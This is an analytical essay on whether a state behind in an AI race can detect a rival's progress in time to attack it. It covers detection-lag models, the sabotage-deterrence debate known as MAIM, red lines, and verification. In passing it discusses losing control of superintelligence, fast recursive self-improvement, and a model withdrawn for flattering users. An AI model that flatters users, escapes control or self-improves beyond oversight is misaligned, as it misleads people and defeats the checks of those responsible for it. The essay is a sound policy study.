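# Whether a state behind in an AI race can tell how far behind it is, and what that does to the timing of an attack

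## What a state must know to judge that it is falling behind

The United States and China both treat advanced artificial intelligence as a source of national power, and there is a growing literature on whether their competition over it could end in war. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. Some analysts think the first state to build AGI could gain a lead that no rival would ever close. A rival that expects this has a reason to use force while force can still help, but to act on that reason it must find out in time that it is losing.

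The leader is the state whose AI programmes are furthest ahead, and the laggard is a rival behind it. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that the laggard could no longer defend itself or catch up. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, lists four things that AGI's advocates think such an advantage might consist of: military and cyber power that no other state could defend against, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics from outside.

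It isn't clear that any of this is possible. The political scientist James Fearon, in the same volume, doubts that AGI could make a state highly confident of disarming a rival whose nuclear forces are well deployed, and he concludes that it would give only limited leverage over a country like the United States or China. Mueller in effect replies that what leaders believe matters more than the truth in determining who attacks whom, so a state that is behind could go to war to stop something that was never going to happen.

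### Preventive and preemptive attack

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study that Mueller led for the US Air Force, distinguishes two motives for attacking first. In a preemptive attack, a state believes that its enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first. In a preventive attack, a state wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because it expects the military balance to shift against it. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of preemption. Preemptive wars are rare, and the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three since 1815. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive.

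Mueller's 2025 chapter uses "preventive attack" to cover cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as war. This broader definition is more useful for AI, because a state that is behind might attack data centres, power supplies, models or researchers. Writers on AI often say "preemptive" when they mean "preventive". For instance, the forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns of "pre-emptive war", but its reasons are mostly about states being unable to trust each other to keep bargains.

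Preemptive and preventive attacks require different knowledge. A state considering preemption has to assess forces that already exist and guess whether the enemy means to use them now, while a state considering prevention has to forecast forces that do not exist yet, which RAND regards as more uncertain. Some cases mix the two, as in 1981, when Israel faced a distant threat but believed it could stop it only by striking at once, because its opportunity was closing. A state behind in AI may well be in that position, with the harm years away and the deadline for preventing it much nearer.

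In the classic version of preventive war, an established power attacks a rising one. German leaders in 1914 thought that Russia's industrialisation would soon make it too strong to defeat, and many of them preferred to fight while they could still win. In the AI case, by contrast, the potential attacker is already behind and its target is pulling further ahead. Both cases involve relative decline, but Germany hoped for victory, whereas an AI laggard might hope only to disrupt its rival's programme, and might accept losing its own AI facilities in exchange.

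Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that strategic desperation drove into a disastrous war. The parallel is loose, and RAND's earlier study did not count Pearl Harbor as an anticipatory attack, on the ground that Japan struck to clear the way for its own conquests. Burdette and Demelash also give a reason to worry more about the leader. They judge war over AGI improbable, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one.

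### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be some division of the spoils that both prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a small model to show why it is puzzling that states fight anyway. Two states, which we can call the leader and the laggard, divide a prize worth 1. The laggard would win a war with probability w, and war would destroy a fraction d of the prize, so fighting is worth w(1 − d) to the laggard. If the leader offers the laggard exactly that amount, the leader keeps 1 − w(1 − d), whereas war would leave it with (1 − w)(1 − d). The difference is d, which means the leader gets everything that peace saves. A leader that knows the laggard's strength will therefore always prefer making this offer to fighting.

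A peaceful bargain can break down when w, the value of war to the laggard, is about to fall. In an invented example, the laggard has an even chance of winning today and war destroys a fifth of the prize, so fighting now is worth 0.4. By next year the leader's AI will have cut the laggard's chance to one in ten, and fighting will be worth 0.08. The leader can promise today to hand over 0.4 every year from now on, but next year it will have no reason to give more than 0.08, and no court can force it to. A laggard that foresees this must choose between a war worth 0.4 now and one good year followed by permanently worse terms. Unless the leader can hand over enough in that first year to make up for all the later ones, the laggard does better to fight.

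The danger of war in this example comes from the size and speed of the shift in power. If the laggard's chance of winning had slipped only from 0.5 to 0.45 and stayed there, its claim would have fallen from 0.4 to 0.36, and the leader could plausibly have made up the difference in advance. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power link several kinds of war that theorists had treated separately, including preemptive war.

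The basic argument comes from Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which also covers preemptive war. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. For states, he shows that no peaceful settlement can hold if striking first rather than second raises the odds of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of what is in dispute.

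In these accounts, bargaining fails even though no state is mistaken about anything. Fearon assumes that the states understand each other's motives perfectly, which suggests that better information alone would not keep the peace. Powell's historical example is Britain in 1939, which moved towards war as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted and decided not to grant it.

Ignorance can also cause wars, and Fearon treats it as a separate mechanism. States hold private information about their strength and have reasons to misreport it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russian view, because the Russians would not have believed a bare announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A state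 leading in AI may face the same dilemma over its best systems.

### Four things the laggard does not know

To tell that it faces a shift of this kind, the laggard has to judge how large the gap is, how fast it is growing, at what point it becomes irreversible, and what the leader would do after that. Spying helps far more with some of these questions than with others. RAND distinguishes between facts that a state has failed to learn and a future that is still undecided.

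A state that is behind could learn the size of the present gap, because somebody in the leader's laboratories knows what the best internal system can do and a well-placed spy could report it. But that information is hard to get. Sarah Kreps points out (Kreps et al.) that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because much of the progress sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. The leader's hidden lead is the distance between its best internal system and the best one that outsiders know about.

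It is harder to establish how fast the gap is growing. The laggard needs several measurements over time, plus some reason to think that the trend will continue. Germany's leaders before 1914 misjudged such a trend when they overestimated the pace of Russian economic growth. Even within the 2025 volume, specialists' forecasts of AI differ by decades. Miles Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps puts it 15 to 30 years off. Their different definitions of the target explain part of the spread, but surely not all of it.

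The leader may not know when the point of no return will come either, in which case spying on the leader would not reveal it. The timing depends on how quickly a state can turn a capable AI system into weapons, factories and growth. Mueller assumes that more than a few years would pass between the arrival of AGI and its wide use in major economies and armed forces. Fearon likewise expects that an idea will need engineering, production and training before armed forces can use it. If they are right, a laggard could lose the race to AGI and still have time to respond. If the new system can rapidly improve itself and design usable weapons, the decisive moment might come soon after the technical breakthrough, or even before outsiders have heard of the breakthrough.

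Finally, the state must judge how the leading state will behave in the future. RAND notes that long-range judgements of this sort can feel easier than short-range ones, because officials fall back on general beliefs about a rival's ideology or regime and stop looking for specific plans. That does not make them more reliable. A government that has yet to acquire a capability may not have decided how to use it, or against whom. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by a private American company. They might also be content to let the Americans get there first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use, in which case attacking the American programme would be self-defeating. The commitment problem also applies, because even if the leading state's current government sincerely means well, a later one with more power may want something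 else.

### The timing condition

Suppose the laggard does eventually reach the right answer. It also has to reach it early enough. The action window is the time left before the leader gains a decisive advantage. The detection lag is the time between a real advance by the leader and the laggard's correct judgement that it has happened. An attack can work only if

detection lag + time to decide and prepare < action window.

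A hypothetical example shows how little slack there may be. Suppose the window for an attack closes 12 months after the leader's breakthrough. Once signs of the breakthrough are visible from outside, the laggard's analysts need 3 months to assess them, and its government then needs 6 months to decide and prepare. If the leader keeps the new system hidden for 4 months, the detection lag, which includes the analysts' 3 months, is 7 months, and the attack comes in month 13, a month too late. If the system stays hidden for 2 months, the attack comes in month 11, a month before the window closes. If it stays hidden for 3 months, the attack comes just as the window closes.

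Any of these quantities can change. Faster progress shortens the window, and if the window is only 10 months, even the 2-month hidden lead makes the attack too late. The laggard can cut the 6 months to very little by preparing in advance, for example by planting access in the leader's computer networks years ahead. It can also speed up its assessment, at a greater risk of error. Taking 1 month instead of 3 would allow it to attack in time despite a 4-month hidden lead (4 + 1 + 6 = 11). The laggard also has to guess the length of the window, so it can be in time without knowing it, or rush to meet a deadline that doesn't exist.

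### When attack pays

Being in time does not make an attack worthwhile. Let p be the laggard's estimate of the probability that the leader is heading for a decisive advantage, L the loss that the laggard would suffer if so, and c the cost of attacking, with retaliation and diplomatic damage included. Waiting costs pL on average. Attacking costs c for certain and, if attacks always succeed, nothing more. So attack pays when pL > c, that is, when

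p > c/L.

A state's estimate of p depends on the size of the gap, its growth and the point of no return. Its estimate of L depends on how it expects the leader to behave later, because a laggard that expects a mild hegemon has less to lose. RAND's framework for weighing a first strike uses similar quantities. It compares the certainty of the threat with the advantage of attacking over suffering the blow, which is L − c here. RAND notes that leaders also need to know how much worse an attack would be than a peace that might have lasted anyway, which is c.

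The rule is crude. It assumes that an attack will succeed, and the threshold doubles if attacks succeed only half the time. It also compares attacking only with doing nothing, but a real government could negotiate, threaten, steal or try to catch up. In the Cuban missile crisis, milder measures were worth trying first because they had some chance of working. The threshold also depends heavily on c. Mueller observes in Kreps and colleagues that an attacker would lose very little by some ways of attacking AI targets, and that even poor odds of success then do little to discourage an attack. At c/L = 0.02, a laggard that sees only a 10% chance of disaster should already strike under the rule, without waiting for any evidence. Attacks small enough to deny also tend to achieve less, however, which pushes the threshold back up. If attacking means nuclear retaliation, c may exceed L, and then even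 certainty of disaster would not justify an attack.

Evidence matters most between those extremes. Take c/L = 0.2, so that the laggard attacks when p is above 20%, and let it start from a prior of 10%. Its intelligence service issues a warning 80% of the time when the leader really is close to a decisive advantage, and 20% of the time when it is not. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a warning is true:

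(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

That probability is over the threshold, so the laggard attacks, even though it is well below even odds. In 1,000 such situations, the service would issue 260 warnings, of which 80 would be true and 180 would be false alarms. The laggard would be right by its own standard to attack after every warning, but more than two-thirds of its attacks would hit a leader that was nowhere near a decisive advantage.

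If the leader conceals its work well enough to cut the 80% to 40%, the same calculation gives 0.04 / 0.22, or about 18%. The laggard then finds the warning too weak to act on and does not attack, even when the warning is true and an attack is warranted. Concealment can therefore prevent an attack by making the warning less convincing, even if the laggard still receives it. It also prevents attacks prompted by false alarms.

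However, this result is sensitive to the prior. If the prior were just above 11% instead of 10%, the weakened warning would clear the threshold, and nobody can measure such a prior to within a percentage point. The calculation also leaves out what the laggard might infer from the absence of a warning, and it assumes that the leader does not anticipate the laggard's reasoning.

A cautious laggard could wait for a second warning. If that warning is as weak as the first and independent of it, the two together bring the estimate back to 31%, the same as a single clear warning would have given. But waiting reduces the time left to attack. In the earlier example, with a hidden lead of 2 months, the attack had one month to spare. If the second warning takes three months to arrive, it will come two months too late to act on.

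## The case that visible progress keeps the peace

If weak warnings lead states both to attack without cause and to miss real threats, seeing a rival's progress more clearly should help. Two proposals from 2025 are based on this idea. One uses visibility to make a threat of sabotage credible, and the other uses it to keep governments from panicking.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), centres on the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI company Scale AI when the paper came out. They expect that if a state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, rival major powers would sabotage the project before it succeeded, because the state might use the AI to dominate everyone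 else or might lose control of it. A state that expects to be sabotaged has less reason to try. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating measures a rival can take against the leader. The rival starts with espionage, to learn what the leader is building and where it is vulnerable. It can then turn to covert sabotage, for example by having an insider tamper with a training run. If that fails, it can launch an open cyberattack on a data centre or its power supply, then a physical strike, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not advocate attacks. They think the danger of sabotage already exists and that states should manage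 it.

How likely must detection be for this to work? Let G be what the leader gains if its bid for dominance succeeds, and K what it loses, compared with never having tried, if rivals wreck the project. Let q be the chance that rivals notice in time and stop it. The bid pays on average when (1 − q)G > qK, so deterrence requires

q > G / (G + K).

If a state would gain nine times as much from dominance as it would lose from a wrecked project, then q, the chance that its bid is stopped, must exceed 90% to deter it. If sabotage works 95% of the time once the laggard notices a bid, the laggard has to notice about 95% of bids in time, which would be hard for any intelligence service. A formal model by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro supports the general idea, showing that a threat of preventive war can deter a build-up that rivals are likely enough to detect.

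Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that a state loses its programme whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it may as well try. This amounts to saying that K is small, and with K near zero, even a very high chance of sabotage would not deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that races anyway. Protecting its data centres would leave the state less money for research, and graded sabotage would push it towards methods that alarm its rivals less. If it kept racing as before, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These effects seem real, but they mostly slow a bid down, and knowing a rival's intentions mainly helps the laggard to justify a bigger attack.

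### What rivals are supposed to see

MAIM assumes that a serious bid for superintelligence would be hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites would easily observe an AI "Manhattan Project", a crash government programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. They expect satellites to find undeclared data centres too, and treat computing power as a guide to capability. In the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks adds that people would notice if several hundred top researchers suddenly went missing.

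Satellites can photograph the building but not the work inside it, so Hendrycks's argument relies on espionage to reveal that work. He calls the United States "basically an open book" on AI and suggests that a single unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging service, would let China read the internal discussions of the main American companies. He says Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the companies' top researchers, and Beijing could put pressure on them through relatives at home. He thinks China probably knows more about what these companies are doing than the American government does. In the interview, he describes what a spy service could do but gives no evidence of what one has learned.

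They also run mostly from the United States to China. In the same interview, Hendrycks says he wants the United States to get better at spying on foreign AI programmes, which suggests that it currently sees less of China's work than China sees of its own. MAIM therefore looks most plausible when the United States leads and China watches. If China took the lead, the United States would have to make the threat while knowing less about its rival than China does now.

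Hendrycks and colleagues propose some measures to keep this visibility from disappearing. They think security that could keep out a superpower is implausible, and they advise against trying to build it. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the attempt would take many years, cause the companies to lose much of their workforce and make the situation less stable. The paper's analogy is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. By the same logic, a state that hardened its AI projects against sabotage would look as if it were preparing to seek dominance.

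*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that states agree to observe each other, as under the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. Inspectors could visit data centres, with AI systems doing some of the checking. The paper also recommends building data centres in remote places, so that an attack on their power supply would not black out a city.

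Miles Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues, would rather both sides had strong security, because he worries that a state could steal a frontier system and use it more recklessly than its makers would. He compares this with nuclear command and control, where the United States and China might each want to break into the other's systems but would on the whole prefer them to be secure. The disagreement is hard to settle because the same break-in can both reassure a laggard about the leader's progress and give it the leader's model.

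*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that rivals may not be able to see enough of each other's progress. Responding to this and other criticisms, Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could drive states to escalate early or by mistake, but they attribute the danger to the race to superintelligence itself, not to MAIM. They seem right about the cause, but the threat of sabotage still depends on visibility, which their answer doesn't provide.

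### Red lines

A deterrent threat also needs a defined event that would trigger an attack. The event that Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks gives a rough example in the interview. OpenAI might have about 200 researchers, and once an AI could do their job, the company could run 100,000 copies at 100 times human speed. Superintelligence might follow in, say, a year.

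One critic, David Abecassis, suggests that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. A laggard that needs two months to notice a recursion and another month to act could interrupt one that takes a year, but not one that takes three weeks. If recursion proves to be that fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would have states agree on earlier red lines with wider safety margins. States would then need to verify something less dramatic than a recursion and agree that it was worth fighting over.

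It may also be unclear when a recursion has begun. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish full autonomy from present-day research, in which AI only assists. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the early stages of such a feedback loop are arguably visible already, because AI engineering now depends so heavily on coding agents. If people withdraw from the research gradually, there may be no particular day on which a rival could say it had become fully autonomous.

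Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that red lines need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts routinely enforce vague standards such as "reasonable" conduct. They accept that a threshold as ill-defined as "AGI" would not work, but they think continuing talks could make a vague threshold more precise, and that if talks failed, the leader would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

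The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. Everyone can tell when the lights go out, so the only uncertainty is how the victim would respond. With a recursion, the laggard may also be unsure whether the forbidden event has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can stop a project without anyone knowing who did it. But if the sabotage is covert enough to pass for a technical fault, it may fail as a warning, because the leader may never realise that anyone has sent one.

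### Kreps on getting through the fog quickly

In her chapter "Racing Toward Clarity", Sarah Kreps makes a hopeful case for visibility that doesn't rely on threats. She argues that the danger comes from the "pre-AGI zone", the long stretch before AGI arrives when states know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far along their rivals are, what those rivals intend or what would provoke them. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself, and others, unable to tell whether its weapons are defensive, assume the worst and arm too. At some point striking early can look safer than waiting. Kreps sees this pattern in the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union fed crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

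If uncertainty is the cause, getting through the uncertain period faster helps, provided that the main players can follow what is happening. Kreps also thinks that AGI, once it existed, would make the world easier to understand. She describes it as "cognitive infrastructure" that could, for example, trace the economic blowback of sanctions or estimate whether a proxy conflict would spread. Governments and companies would run their own simulation systems but share protocols for testing them. Even partial agreement about a move's likely consequences would give diplomats a starting point. She recognises that such systems could also amplify errors if leaders trusted them too much, so she wants armed forces to begin testing them early.

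All this depends on Kreps's explicit assumption that AI development is moderately transparent. Key governments and rival companies could follow progress through published evaluations, the scale of computing used in training, and disclosures about models, while developers could keep their architectures and training data secret. Kreps also thinks that much AI progress is hard to see from outside, so moderate transparency is better read as a condition her argument needs than as a description of the world. She hopes that tools such as open hardware audits and tracking of computing power and data centres' energy signatures could bring it about.

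Kreps also admits that a state may lose by disclosing if its rival stays secret, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In an illustrative scoring, each state gets 3 points if both disclose and 1 if both hide. If only one discloses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each state then scores one point more by hiding, whatever its rival does, so both hide and get 1 instead of 3. Kreps suggests that China might decide that secrecy gives it an advantage in modelling crises or in deception. She proposes small steps that each side can verify, so that neither risks much at any one time. This is a standard remedy for repeated dilemmas, but it works less well if a single hidden advance could decide the contest.

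### Brundage's objection

In the next chapter of the same volume, Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because companies that are racing cut corners. Outside testers used to have months with some models before release, but by 2025 they typically had days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Brundage accepts that better safety procedures explain some of the acceleration, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered its users.

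He expects the same pressure to reach armed forces. One possible result is a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other and do great damage before any person can step in. He likens this to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Another is an attack by a state that believes its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent and decides, on incomplete information, that it cannot wait. The Cold War became fairly stable only after the superpowers had spent a long time developing strategic ideas and learning to talk to each other, but AI could transform the situation in weeks or months.

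Kreps's case depends on the yearly risk staying roughly constant as development speeds up. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war is 2% in each year of the pre-AGI zone. The cumulative chance is about 33% over 20 years, and halving the period to 10 years reduces it to about 18%. But if the faster pace also doubles the yearly risk to 4%, the chance over 10 years is about 34%, so speeding up doesn't reduce the risk. On Brundage's own forecast, this period would be over by the end of 2027, so faster development could shorten it only slightly.

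Speed may also reduce the visibility that Kreps relies on. The volume's editors think the dispute depends partly on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI might reduce misperception, but they expect a race towards it to create uncertainty about the balance of power and fear of being overtaken. They add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's clandestine cyberattacks had already compromised it. This also counts against MAIM, since covert sabotage is one of its main instruments.

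Brundage does not oppose transparency, and he expects an intermediate amount of it by default because outsiders can roughly estimate a country's computing power. He thinks even knowing exactly where the hardware sits would not be enough, since one country can run a data centre in another, the same chips can serve many purposes, and better algorithms get more out of them. He wants common safety standards first, then verification, with trade penalties and, in extreme cases, a threat of force against violators. Hendrycks and Khoja expect mutual threats to come first and give states a reason to accept verification. Brundage's order would give an attack a clearer justification, but rivals would have to agree on rules before anything had forced them to.

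### Seeing enough to threaten, and enough not to panic

MAIM and Kreps's argument depend on rivals knowing different things about each other. MAIM depends on the laggard recognising a bid for dominance while it can still be stopped, and on the leader believing that the laggard will. The leader's knowledge of the laggard's research matters much less. Kreps's argument depends on each side knowing roughly where the other stands, including during the long stretches when nothing alarming is happening. The policies also differ, since MAIM is meant to delay superintelligence for some years and Kreps wants to reach AGI sooner.

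The intelligence service in the earlier example, which missed 20 real bids in 1,000 situations and raised 180 false alarms, shows how much these needs differ. Under MAIM, the 20 missed bids matter most, because the chance of going undetected tempts a leader to make a bid. Kreps would worry more about the 180 false alarms. If the service caught every real bid but its false-alarm rate stayed at 20%, it would still raise all 180. Cutting that rate to 5% would reduce them to 45, even if the service still missed 20 real bids.

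However, false alarms still matter for MAIM, because successful deterrence makes real bids rarer. Suppose it reduces them from 100 in 1,000 to 20. The original service would then issue 16 true warnings and 196 false ones, so fewer than 8% of its warnings would be correct. That is well below the 20% threshold, so the laggard would stop acting on them, and a leader that worked this out would have little to fear from making a bid. To keep the threat credible, the service would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to about 6.5%.

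## The case that rivals cannot see enough to act in time

A state would need good evidence about what its rival is building to cut false alarms that far, and several critics of MAIM doubt that either side could get it. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues in the AI Frontiers essay on observability that MAIM could work, but only if each state can follow the other's research closely enough to know when to step in.

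### The signs a rival would watch

Arnold starts with chips, data centres and total computing power, which a foreign intelligence service can track most easily. He agrees that states should watch them, but he thinks they are poor guides to progress and can lead states to overestimate or underestimate it.

In his example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is in fact preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. Washington sabotages the project and China retaliates. In his example of a missed alarm, a Chinese laboratory adopts a powerful new model architecture, American spies fail to notice, and China reaches superintelligence first.

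For this reason Arnold wants states to track new algorithms, new architectures and ways of learning more from less data, along with talent and energy. Tracking hardware alone isn't enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose American analysts think a dangerous project needs 300,000 chips, and they watch for any site that large. If Chinese developers find a method three times as efficient, they will need only 100,000 chips, and the analysts will miss the project. The analysts could lower their threshold to 100,000, but then they would also flag many more ordinary commercial sites.

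Arnold's main real-world example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 cost much less to build than American frontier models, and its developers credited this partly to better algorithms. Arnold cites a report in The Cipher Brief, a security publication, that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The case shows that people who watch hardware can miss an advance in methods. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, because DeepSeek let anyone download the model and the company was catching up with the leaders rather than pulling ahead. An intelligence service that had watched DeepSeek more closely might have seen R1 coming.

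The number of places to watch adds to the difficulty. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some of them spread over several sites, and more in allied countries. Like Hendrycks, he thinks China can watch American laboratories more easily than the United States can watch Chinese ones, partly because Chinese companies have close ties to a state that can freely watch its own citizens. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists two conditions for a stable standoff based on threats of sabotage: each side must be able to see enough of what the other is doing, and each must be able to carry out its threats.

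The leader may also lie about its progress. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to spread false information that makes its programme look less advanced than it is. If the laggard expects this, evidence that the leader is struggling will do little to reassure it, even when the evidence is true.

Arnold's essay conflates three problems that need different remedies. The two states may never have agreed which development would justify sabotage. They may have agreed, but the laggard cannot see when the leader reaches that development. Or the laggard may see it but have too little time left to respond.

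### No agreed line

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, mainly objects that MAIM lacks a usable red line. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, so its disagreement with MAIM is about method. Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The other four concern whether the threat is believable and severe enough, and whether its target weighs harms and benefits at all.

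An intelligence recursion, the red line that MAIM's proponents prefer, may arrive so gradually that no single step towards it seems to justify a war. Strategists call this "salami slicing". Wildeford and Delaney raise the same problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, asking where China should draw the line if the United States moves towards superintelligence gradually.

States could draw the line earlier, at the abilities that would make a recursion possible. But Abecassis points out that AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that a company builds to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, so a ban on models that can do AI research would also cover models built to write software. He doubts that states could enforce so broad a ban and still enjoy the benefits of AI progress, which MAIM is meant to preserve.

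*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that vague red lines can still deter. Nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country will shoot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no NATO country ever would. This is a fair point about the threatened state, but the state making the threat still has to know when to act.

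One way around this is to be vague in public and precise in private. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States write a detailed, largely classified framework for its own officials and publish a short, deliberately less specific statement. The proposal aims to deter foreign theft and sabotage of American AI, and it treats the lack of such a strategy as a significant gap. A state that is behind could use the same arrangement to decide when to attack. But if Washington has not yet settled how it would respond to an attack on its own AI industry, it presumably won't agree with Beijing soon on which projects would justify an attack.

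### No way to see the line crossed

Even if the two governments agreed on a line, it would be hard to tell when a model will cross it, because developers themselves cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding flaws in software. Abecassis adds that a model's abilities can grow a good deal after its main training, through further training or through software that lets it use tools and work on long tasks. A model that an inspector tests and finds harmless could therefore be dangerous a few months later. A foreign government has to make the same judgement from a distance, partly by interpreting spies' reports of what the developers think.

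Wildeford and Delaney think a state might hide a whole project by spreading the computing over many sites or putting it underground. They also think a rival might misjudge an AI system's offensive power even if the work went on in the open. MAIM's defenders answer the first concern better than the second. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury. That helps a state that is behind find the building, but it still needs espionage to learn what the AI inside is doing.

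The poor security that makes such espionage easy may not last. One defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, agrees that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter doesn't think this is a serious problem while security is terrible and there are few frontier data centres, but expects states will eventually have to deal with it.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections, which states would demand under threat of sabotage, will let rivals see enough to act in time. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat works only if the laggard can tell when the leader has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to tell. Otherwise it would have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which he regards as unprecedented blackmail that the leader would have reason to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence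 can begin with the spying and sabotage that states are already capable of, and that formal verification can come later. This avoids the circularity if today's spying is good enough for deterrence to begin, which Arnold disputes.

The commenter also suggests, more promisingly, that a state could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data centre. The laggard would then be looking for a construction project, and would not need to know what the leader's models could do. But a leader could cross the more important line in an ordinary data centre above ground.

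Researchers are working on better tools. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 candidate mechanisms for checking compliance with an international agreement, including some for finding covert projects and others for checking how declared chips are used. The paper ranks them informally by weighing their likely effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy and the research still needed. A state that is behind and had to decide this year whether to act could not count on having them.

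### Too little time after seeing it

Abecassis objects that a recursion is about the latest possible point to draw a line. He borrows the term "breakout" from nuclear policy, where it means moving quickly from permitted activity to a bomb. In AI, a state might move quickly from automated software development, which everyone would allow, to a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days, and doubts that spies or inspectors could keep up with it.

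Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months to years would give rivals more time to act. Delaney argues that China may not notice in time if AI improves too quickly. If it improves slowly enough, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, and China will have no need to attack. He thinks China would probably have time to respond if the pace falls between these extremes. He also says that a sudden jump would be surprising, given how steady progress has been.

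A year may be less time than it sounds, though. If a recursion starts at the normal speed of research and doubles that speed every two months, the leader will have done about 2.9 months' worth of ordinary research after two months, which puts it less than a month ahead of schedule. After six months it will have done about 20 months' worth, and after a year about 182. About half of the year's progress comes in the last two months. A laggard judging by results would see almost nothing unusual at the start, when it had the most time to act, and would get its clearest evidence near the end. It would do better if it could observe the recursion directly, for example by learning that the leader had moved its chips from serving customers to running AI researchers.

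The laggard may also need time for more than one attack. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run has been sabotaged can resume from a saved copy of the model. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both projects slowed down without stopping, though he admits that the sample is small.

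Arnold expects the shortage of time to make states more aggressive as well as less effective. A government that believes waiting could mean permanent subjection may attack on weak evidence. The leader can foresee this and may attack the laggard first. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

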